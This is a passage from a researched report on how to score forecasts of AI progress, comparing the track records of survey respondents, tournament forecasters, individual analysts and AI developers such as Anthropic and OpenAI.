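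The result also depends on which questions the evaluator combines. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-making foundation, published an analysis of 69 resolved questions from a Metaculus tournament on AI progress that showed no overall bias. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, but these errors offset one another. Ajeya Cotra reviewed her own forecasts for 2025 on the blog Planned Obsolescence and found the reverse pattern. She had somewhat overestimated progress on benchmarks and greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue.

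Evaluators must define the direction of each error before averaging. A lower loss or an earlier date means faster progress, so Open Philanthropy's analysis reversed the questions where a lower number was a better outcome. It also used each outcome's position within the forecast distribution instead of the raw error, which allowed it to combine questions with different units.

AI Futures Project scored the *AI 2027* scenario with a "pace of progress" ratio, which in its simplest form is actual progress divided by predicted progress. A ratio of 1 means progress matched the scenario's pace, and 0.5 means it was half as fast. Suppose a scenario predicts that a benchmark score will rise from 50 to 80 in a year, and the score reaches 70. The ratio is 20/30, or about 0.67. If the evaluator decides that the starting score was really 60, the ratio falls to 10/20, or 0.5. A disagreement of that size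 is realistic, since the two starting values for SWE-bench Verified in the AI Digest survey were almost ten points apart.

The group reported an overall pace of about 65%, which it calculated by averaging within categories such as benchmarks and compute, then across them. A simple average of the 15 predictions is 75%, and their median is 84%. Seven of the 15 were about compute, and the group reasonably didn't want those to dominate. A forecaster could raise the simple average by adding many quantities that are nearly certain to keep pace, such as the size of data centres already under construction.

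Averaging within a category can also hide errors. One category had a pace of about 80%, but one of the graders explained in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that this averaged revenue, which was ahead of the scenario, and company valuation, which was behind. The ratio is also lopsided. Progress at twice the predicted pace gives 2, which is 1 away from perfect, while progress at half the pace gives 0.5, which is only 0.5 away. Taking logarithms makes the two errors equal, and an evaluator needs to do this before comparing a forecaster who predicted progress that was too fast with one who predicted progress that was too slow.

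### Dates that have not arrived

An evaluator can score a forecast of a date by converting it into probabilities for a series of deadlines. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI will reach some milestone by the end of 2026, 50% by the end of 2028 and 75% by the end of 2032. If AI hasn't reached the milestone by the end of 2026, the first forecast scores 0.09 and the other two can't be scored yet. If it has, all three can be scored immediately, at 0.49, 0.25 and 0.06.

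This asymmetry can badly distort a record. Suppose 100 milestones each have a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and ten have arrived by 2027. An evaluator who scores only the resolved questions in 2027 will have ten outcomes, all "yes". A forecaster who gave each milestone the correct 30% will have an average Brier score of 0.49, and one who gave each of them 90% will have 0.01. If 30 milestones have arrived by the end of 2030 and 70 have not, the first forecaster's average will be 0.21 and the second's 0.57.

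Evaluators can prevent this by scoring only the deadlines that have passed, whether or not the event came early. Metaculus faces the same problem because it averages a forecaster's score over the time a question is open. Its example is whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030. "Yes" can come at any time, but "no" can come only at the end. If the average stopped when the answer became known, a forecaster could gain by saying almost 100% at first and lowering the figure later. The high forecasts would get nearly all the weight if a landing came early, but little weight if none came. Metaculus therefore continues the average to the planned closing date and counts the score for the remaining time as zero.

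Even fair scoring rules favour forecasts of late arrival while some milestones have yet to be reached. Someone who says a milestone will never arrive has a perfect Brier score until it does. If a milestone hasn't arrived by the last date forecasters could choose, Metaculus scores only the probability each forecaster put after that date. A forecaster who put 30% there gets a log score of 1.20.

A forecast that gives a date but no probability is harder to score, because the evaluator has to assume the probability. Anthropic's forecast of systems with Nobel-level intellect in "late 2026 or early 2027" could be a median, which would mean a 50% chance that such systems exist by the end of that period. The Brier score would then be 0.25 whether or not they do. If the evaluator instead assumes that Anthropic was 90% confident, the score is 0.01 if the systems exist by then and 0.81 if they don't.

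### Scenarios and verbal claims

If a scenario has ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 11%. Evaluators therefore break scenarios into separate claims, but they have to decide which sentences count. AI Futures Project judged *AI 2027* passage by passage. It acknowledged that some passages were easy because they described things that were already true when the scenario came out. *AI 2027* also predicted that coding systems would take instructions through workplace chat apps such as Slack. AI Futures Project didn't think this was especially common by the end of 2025, but judged the spirit of the prediction correct because people were using such systems more autonomously.

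Another reader might grade the same text differently. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a forum post from autumn 2025, put reality about one month behind the scenario. At 65% of the scenario's pace, reality would have been about two months behind by then. The two assessments covered different periods and different claims, so both could be right.

Scorers also have to choose how to count predictions whose outcomes aren't yet known. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades an influential 2024 essay that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. Of eight major predictions, it rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The success rate is 75% if only the on-track and wrong predictions count, and 38% if all eight do. An "on track" rating is itself a forecast, because the predicted event hasn't happened. The scorecard partly offsets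 this by stating in advance what evidence would change each grade.

With phrases such as "could" and "we expect", the evaluator has to supply the probability. Any of these readings is defensible:

| Phrase | Reading | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| "could" | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| "could" | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| "could" | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "we expect" | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
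| "we expect" | 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Forecasts often lack a clear deadline too. OpenAI said it expected its models to cross a biological risk threshold "in the near future". Suppose an evaluator reads "expect" as 90%, and a model crosses the threshold nine months later. If "near future" means a year, the forecast scores 0.01, close to perfect. If it means six months, the forecast scores 0.81. An evaluator can at least decide how to interpret such terms before looking at the outcomes, and apply the same interpretations to developers and independent groups.

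Vague wording helps the forecaster who uses it. In the AI safety podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, and that writing a detailed scenario meant giving up that advantage. "Could" is especially safe because it is compatible with either outcome. Proper scoring rules can't encourage honesty here, because the evaluator chose the probability and the forecaster can always say they meant a different one.

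## The accuracy of independent forecasters so far

Most of the independent forecasts that researchers have scored included numbers and deadlines, so scoring them took less interpretation than scoring a scenario or a verbal claim would. The forecasters still can't be ranked against each other, because they answered different questions in different years. The AI Digest survey deserves the most weight because it is recent, its questions were precise, and hundreds of people answered them about a year in advance.

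### The AI Digest 2025 survey

Respondents forecast the best score on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their medians with the outcomes:

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast minus outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
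| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% (revised) | −12.6 points |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the performance of the code a system starts with and a score of 1 matches a baseline set by human experts, so respondents correctly expected AI to do slightly better than the experts.

The median forecasts were all closer to the outcomes than a "no change" forecast would have been. A "no change" forecast would have been 48 points too low on OSWorld and 47 points too low on Cybench. The margin was small on SWE-bench Verified, where "no change" from o3's 71.7% would have been nine points too low and the respondents' median was seven points too high.

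The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. The median forecast was about 30% below the outcome among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3 and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards, so the errors partly cancelled. Epoch AI's analyst made a less accurate forecast in May 2025, when he expected the score to end the year clearly above 50%. He still thinks a forecast of 75% would have been reasonable at the time.

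Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome, and roughly a third did. On the five benchmarks, between 70% (Cybench) and 87% (SWE-bench Verified) of these ranges contained the outcome, with an average of 81%. This is limited evidence of good calibration, because everyone who answered a question was forecasting the same outcome. The group was therefore tested only five times, on five benchmarks in one year, however many people took part.

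Respondents did less well on OpenAI's risk ratings. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity rating from low to medium, 65% that it would do the same for model autonomy, and 30% that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high. All three happened. The Brier scores of those medians are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, which average 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three questions about one company can't show much. On the third question, many respondents argued that models would struggle to invent truly novel threats. Epoch AI thinks they were right, but under OpenAI's definition a model also qualified if it could help someone with basic training to create a threat.

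The survey's most striking error was in forecasting the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, meaning the yearly total implied by current sales. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the stated figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. The outdated figure therefore explains roughly half of the error in proportional terms. The other half came from underestimating growth. Revenue rose to about 4.8 times its starting level in a year, while many respondents had written that they expected it to double or triple. Only 58% of respondents' 80% ranges contained the outcome.

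Respondents did, however, overestimate how much public concern would grow. They expected the share of Americans naming computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem to rise from about 0.4% to 2%, but it rose to only about 0.6%.

Epoch AI also checked whether people who expected human-level AI soon were better at forecasting benchmarks. Those who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 gave more aggressive forecasts. Their average score was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for everyone else, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2 (higher is better). The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

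This doesn't show whether believers or sceptics forecast better, because the survey had few real sceptics. Ninety percent of respondents expected such machines by 2040, so even their "long" timelines were short by most people's standards. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that the machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI also points out that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still have long timelines, if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to real work.

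### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran an earlier exercise with a wider range of opinion. From June to October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, it brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, and the institute scored the forecasts on those questions.

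On AI, both groups were badly surprised. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
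| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave these outcomes 2.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did, but the two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

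The climate questions help explain this. Experts expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the total was 0.01 million. In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Because the experts did better on the AI questions, "parity" is a poor summary of those results. But one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, could have produced all four AI outcomes, so they are not four independent tests.

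Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute notes that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and "no change" is hard to beat on those. It would have been a very inaccurate forecast for MATH. The result is a good reason to include simple baselines in any evaluation, but it doesn't show that these algorithms beat people on AI questions.

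Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so it gave the institute little help in deciding whose views on that risk to trust.

### The LEAP panel's first results

The Forecasting Research Institute has not yet published a full accuracy report for its LEAP panel, and few of the questions have come due. The clearest early result concerns LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming problems. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%. AI therefore reached the level forecast for 2030 about five years early, and the best score for 2026 can't be lower than 33%.

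The benchmark exaggerates the size of the jump. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set has only 15 problems, so each is worth almost seven percentage points. GPT-5.2 solved five. The best earlier models had solved only one each, but three different problems between them. The forecast of 14%, or about two problems, was still clearly too low, by three problems or more.

For this question the institute's summary gives only the expert median for 2026, but another question allows a comparison between groups. In April and May 2026, panelists forecast the longest time horizon, at 80% success, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The starting value was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before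 the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos.

That already exceeded the public's median and was within half an hour of the other two, with almost eight months left. If this horizon doubled only every 197 days, the slowest trend METR has fitted to its 50% horizons, it would pass seven hours by the end of December. All three medians will probably be too low, unless METR cannot measure the strongest models or developers withhold them.

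### When AI would match the superforecasters

Forecasters have also predicted when AI would match them at forecasting. The usual benchmark is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute uses to compare AI systems' forecasts of real events with those of superforecasters. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* compared two guesses. Nate Silver, known for his election forecasts, thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen thought it would need one or two.

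LEAP panelists answered a stricter question, about when AI would beat the superforecasters' score. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. People who simply extended the trend line had long expected AI to overtake the best humans in 2026 or 2027, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026).

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were probably as accurate as superforecasters. The leading entry came from the company Cassi AI. If its system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance 41% of the time. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction platforms.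 Those questions often require judgment about one-off events, while ForecastBench's other questions come from data series such as share prices.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had already objected to this kind of comparison. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that many panelists who expected an early AI win also thought it wouldn't mean much. Their main complaint was that the human score comes from a single round in 2024. AI systems have since answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust statistically for difficulty. They also said that many questions reward access to data more than judgment and that, with new AI entries every two weeks, one will eventually pass the human score by luck.

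Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute concedes the company's main point, saying that its own extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. When Good Judgment wrote, it could also argue that superforecasters' error on the platform questions was about a third lower than that of the nearest AI, but that argument no longer held after the July results.

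In a contest run by Metaculus, professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season, so the comparison doesn't rely on the old human baseline. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). A year earlier, the professionals had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time.

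Two separate contests now suggest that AI and human forecasters are about equally accurate on ordinary forecasting questions, so Cowen's guess looks right and Silver's looks far too late. The LEAP medians can't be graded yet, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that AI has won. If AI pulls clearly ahead before 2028, all three groups will have predicted too late a date, though the superforecasters will have been the closest.

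Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

### Analysts who scored themselves in 2026

Surveys show what a group got wrong. Individual analysts can explain why they got it wrong, though they also choose how to grade themselves.

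In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra picked five kinds of task and named an easier and a harder version of each. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of the year, and about 20% for each harder one. If those probabilities were right, AI should manage about five of the ten. On the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), she reviewed them as of 13 August:

| Kind of task | Easier version (80%) | Harder version (20%) |
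|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Done: finished a Pokémon game | Not done: play Slay the Spire 2 like a practised top player |
| Organising events | Unclear: a child's birthday party | Clearly not done: a wedding with 100 guests |
| Making videos | Close: a coherent four-minute film | Not done: a festival-quality short film |
| Designing games | Probably done: a simple visual novel | Not done: a long, high-quality text game |
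| Mathematics | Done: the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done in spirit: a paper for a top journal |

Cotra concludes that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. By a generous count, it had reached four of the ten with more than four months to go, which is also roughly the number her original probabilities implied. The strongest evidence that she underestimated progress is the mathematics paper, which she had thought unlikely, and a separate forecast of the 50% time horizon that already looked too low by early March. She was an experienced forecaster who had finished third in the AI Digest survey.

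Cotra graded her predictions with a lot of help from two AI models, which gave different answers about the birthday party. One answered that it had probably happened without anyone documenting it, but Cotra sided with the other. She also notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI. Parties and weddings, where an organiser has to deal with guests and suppliers, were among the tasks AI was slowest to master.

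In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt similarly concludes that he underestimated AI on some software tasks. He had expected AI's time horizon to be about four times as long on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas as on METR's tasks. He now thinks it is about 20 times as long, and that more than 100 times is plausible. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is roughly 12 hours, so a factor of four would imply a time horizon of about 48 working hours on these tasks, and a factor of 20 would imply about 240 hours, or six working weeks.

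Greenblatt had underrated how much it helps AI when a task's results are easy to check. Developers can train a model on such tasks more easily, and the model can write its own tests and keep correcting its work until it passes them. One bad decision rarely ruins the result. On two large software projects, he judged that AI had done three to 12 months' worth of useful human work, though the code quality was low and he had to nudge it somewhat. On a machine-learning research task that needed good ideas, it did between a few days' and just over a week's worth.

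These are one person's estimates on tasks he hasn't named, so nobody else can check the factor of 20. He also reports evidence in the other direction. AI's judgment was improving more slowly than its other skills, and he estimates that AI's time horizon on typical tasks inside AI companies is a half or a third of METR's figure. Even so, he raised his probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

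### What the older records showed

In 2023 several analysts assessed how accurately the forecasting platform Metaculus had predicted AI developments. One calculated an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.237 on yes-or-no questions and called this near chance, since answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Metaculus replied that the analyst had used only a small part of its record. On all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, the crowd's forecast scored 0.207, and the platform's separate forecast, which gives more weight to forecasters with better track records, scored 0.182.

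Metaculus also disputed what "near chance" means, because even good forecasts score close to 0.25 when events are hard to predict. In its simulations, a perfectly calibrated crowd giving the same probabilities scored worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time.

Metaculus was right that the crowd's Brier score of 0.207 is better than guessing 50% on every question, but that is an easy baseline to beat. If 30% of the events had happened, someone who answered 30% to every question would have scored 0.21, about the same as the crowd. The evidence for the crowd's accuracy is stronger on the 88 questions about numbers and dates, where its CRPS was 0.096, against 0.172 for a flat forecast. The weighted forecast did slightly worse than the crowd, at 0.103.

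In a later, less favorable analysis of a Metaculus tournament with prize money, Open Philanthropy found that the platform's forecasts on AI progress only narrowly beat a flat distribution. On a log score where higher is better, they averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the site's questions about numbers and dates. About 70% of the forecasts beat the flat one. This is a better result than it seems, because even a perfect forecast of the sum of two dice beats a flat one only two times in three. The low average score is stronger evidence against the forecasts, although AI questions may be harder than the site's others.

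AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016 about when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, judged that the experts had expected about nine of these by early 2023 and that ten had happened. Their Brier score was 0.19. Multiplying or dividing all their expected times by 1.5 would have given a worse score, 0.26 or 0.27, so the overall pace they expected was about right.

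The experts' advantage over a simple baseline was small. Someone who knew only that ten of the 32 tasks would become feasible, and so gave each a 31% chance, would have had a Brier score of 0.215. Levermore had to judge from public evidence whether each task was feasible, and he estimated that the true number was between seven and 15. He found that AI had progressed faster than the experts expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

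Levermore published on 1 March 2023, two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, and his reassuring conclusion about the overall pace of progress was soon out of date. By 2025, the 2022 tournament forecasts had proved much too cautious about language and mathematics, which are close to the areas where he had already found experts' forecasts falling behind.

### Which forecasts were too low, and whose

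Forecasters have most often underestimated progress on well-defined tests of language, mathematics and computer skills. SWE-bench Verified is the clearest exception, perhaps because o3 had just made a large jump on it. Forecasters as a group show little sign of having learned to correct for their underestimates. The AI Digest medians were much closer to the actual results than those of the 2022 tournament, but the LEAP experts' forecasts were again far too low a year later.

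Forecasters have overestimated outcomes that depend on more than the technology, including public concern and the number of research papers. Their overestimate of growth in compute is harder to interpret, because some of the Metaculus questions behind it were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, not AI. Revenue is an exception, because it also depends on customers but grew far faster than forecasters expected.

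The type of forecaster is a limited guide to accuracy. AI experts forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, but by 2026 the superforecasters on the LEAP panel often expected faster progress than the experts did. The superforecasters' median date for an eight-hour time horizon at 80% success was 2028, while the experts' was 2030. The AI Digest respondents' good results cannot be attributed to their enthusiasm for AI either, because they forecast different benchmarks from the LEAP experts and no one has scored both groups on the same ones.

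Accuracy has depended more on how many people's forecasts are combined than on which group made them. In the 2022 tournament, the median of participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the most and least accurate groups.

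## The accuracy of developers, and the questions both sides answered

Nobody has scored developers' forecasts as thoroughly as researchers have scored surveys and tournaments. Evaluators have to work from scattered remarks that other people have collected, so every judgment of the developers' accuracy involves some interpretation.

### Dated claims and their outcomes

The table lists eight claims with deadlines up to the end of 2026. Most of the wording comes from jessicata's collection, and Altman's comes from his blog. The probabilities are rough estimates based on words such as "expect", because none of the speakers gave a number.

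| Claim | Deadline | Implied probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI (2024): AI will "probably" be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Above 50% | Did not happen |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI (January 2025): "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | End of 2025 | Unclear | Disputed |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic (March 2025): AI will write 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Above 50% | Did not happen, on most readings |
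| Amodei (same occasion): AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2026 | Unclear | True of some engineers |
| OpenAI (2025): AI will be capable of "very small discoveries" | End of 2026 | Above 50% | Happened |
| Julian Schrittwieser, Anthropic researcher (2025): models will work autonomously for eight hours | Mid-2026 | Well above 50% | Happened, at 50% success |
| OpenAI (October 2025): an automated research intern | September 2026 | None, because it was a goal | OpenAI says it succeeded |
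| Musk (2025): superintelligence this year or "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Close to 100% | Due at the end of 2026 |

Musk took the largest risk. If "for sure" means 100% and the event doesn't happen, his log score is infinite.

Schrittwieser was giving his own view, so his forecast doesn't count as Anthropic's. Judged by METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it came true months before his deadline. But that estimate is for 50% success, and Schrittwieser hadn't said how reliable the models would be. At 80% success, METR's estimate for a stronger model in May was only about three hours.

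### Amodei's forecast about code

Amodei made his forecast on 10 March 2025 in a public interview, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He didn't say whose code he meant.

If he meant everyone's code, he was badly wrong. After six months, The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F and estimated from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code, but only 20–25% of the code that reached production. Amodei's 90% was 50 points above even the higher estimate, so a forecast of zero would have been closer. A chatbot's summary of surveys is poor evidence, but the estimates would have to be far too low for his forecast to have been right.

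Amodei later defended the forecast in a conversation with Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, saying it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams but not all. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt concluded that AI was writing about 90% of merged lines (those accepted into the shared code) on only a minority of teams. He put the company's average nearer 50%.

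Even on this more generous reading, the forecast was only slightly better than a forecast of no change. Before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code. If the true figure in September was 50%, Amodei's forecast was 40 points too high, and a forecast of no change would have been almost 50 points too low.

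He was right about the direction, though. Anthropic later reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code in May 2026, according to VibecodedThis' *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes Over 80% of Its Own Production Code*. This suggests the company as a whole had still not reached 90% eight months after the deadline.

In the second half of the forecast, Amodei said only that AI "may" write "essentially all" code within 12 months, so it is almost impossible to prove wrong. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said in January 2026 that he had written no code himself for more than two months (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). By the March deadline, the forecast was true of Cherny's code but probably not of Anthropic's as a whole.

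Even a correct forecast of AI's share of code would have been little help in predicting its effect on work. In autumn 2025, Anthropic's employees reported that Claude sped them up by only 20–40%, although it probably already wrote most of the code they committed. In 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in code output but called that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because counting lines rewards volume over quality.

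### Agents, discoveries and a research intern

Altman's full sentence added that the agents would "materially change the output of companies". AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks his forecast as missed. That is fair if he meant what most readers probably understood, a visible change across the economy. But Altman wrote only that people "may" see the "first" such agents. By the end of 2025 Cherny was using one for all his programming, so a lenient grader could count the forecast as correct.

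OpenAI's forecast of "very small discoveries" in 2026 was right and may have been too cautious. Early that year, mathematicians used a Google Gemini model on about 700 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and got 13 solutions, one of which they considered mildly interesting. That fits OpenAI's description. By August, AI systems had proved dozens of obscure theorems, and in November Pachocki described results from a recent OpenAI model as groundbreaking. OpenAI had not expected "more significant discoveries" until 2028. Cotra, an outsider, had also thought it unlikely that AI would write a paper for a top mathematics journal in 2026. Both seem to have underestimated AI in mathematics, so OpenAI's inside knowledge doesn't appear to have given it much advantage here.

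In October 2025, Altman announced the research intern as an internal goal, along with a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He warned that "we may totally fail at this goal", as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. Pachocki later said that researchers could delegate tasks to the intern that take a person a few days, in an interview covered by The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*.

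OpenAI declared the goal met on 6 September 2026, in *Research acceleration* (2026). It defined the intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Pachocki's description had not restricted the intern to well-defined tasks. The new definition also left out the original announcement's detail that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

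OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded, and excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome. It found that success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and tasks of a few days are several times as long. These results are compatible with OpenAI's claim, because an intern may need help, but they are not strong evidence for it. OpenAI also defined the target and measured the result itself, so this is weaker evidence of forecasting accuracy than a forecast judged by an outsider.

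### How press attention shapes the record

AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts by August 2026, and one came true. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI companies, made that one, a bet that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Amodei, Altman and Musk made three of the four that failed. A reader could easily conclude that developers got none of their three forecasts right.

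But the site, by its own description, logs "the loudest public predictions", and loud predictions are usually bold. Suppose executives make 20 forecasts. Sixteen are modest and have a 75% chance of coming true, and four are bold and have a 25% chance. About 13 of the 20 should come true. If reporters cover only the bold ones, about one in four of the publicly recorded forecasts should come true, even if the executives judged every probability perfectly. Most of the predictions for 2025 in jessicata's collection overestimated AI, and she similarly warns that people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to make notable predictions about the near future.

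Independent forecasters can suffer from the same effect, but survey panels and platforms set their questions in advance and publish every answer. Developers lack these safeguards, and they also publish selectively in their own favour.

Reporters also make claims bolder by leaving out qualifications. Three days after Amodei's interview, *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) stated that AI would soon write "90% of all the code produced". A photo caption omitted Amodei's "may" and said AI would be writing all code within a year.

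Some reporters also treated OpenAI's plan for an AI research intern as a forecast. The Information called it a "very specific prediction", though Altman had presented it as a goal. After OpenAI said it had met the goal, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that its agents produced over three days of "research output" for each day of human work. But OpenAI had measured how long the agents ran, which was 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. That total includes time agents spend on tasks they fail. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explained that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

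An evaluator should therefore read a developer's original words before grading the forecast. Altman's forecast, for example, looks much worse in a headline than on his blog, though Amodei's forecast about code fails on most readings even in his own words.

### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI

Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 is the most important developer forecast with a near deadline, and an independent forecaster has assigned it a probability. Anthropic announced the forecast in March 2025 with its recommendations for the US government's AI action plan. In November 2025, Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that he knew of no other AI company with an official date for AI this capable.

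The definition comes mostly from Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Powerful AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could do anything a remote worker can do with a computer, and work alone on a task for days or weeks. The computers used to train it could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

Nobody can settle a forecast about being "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" as it stands, so Greenblatt turned the description into three abilities:

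- AI can do virtually all of the research needed to improve AI, at least about as fast as people would.
- In most relevant scientific fields, AI can do virtually all the research at a given company or laboratory that people could do remotely.
- AI can do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

He would consider the forecast clearly wrong if AI obviously could not do these things at the start of July 2027. That allows two extra months, because he reads "early 2027" as the first four months of the year. The first ability should be the easiest to judge, at least for staff at AI companies. The public might have to wait longer if a company did not release its best model.

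Anthropic never gave a probability, and its wording varied. The announcement said "we expect", which suggests a probability above 50%. The document it sent to the government said that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Amodei's earlier essay was weaker still, saying that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Greenblatt assumed a probability of 50% for Anthropic, and himself gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true.

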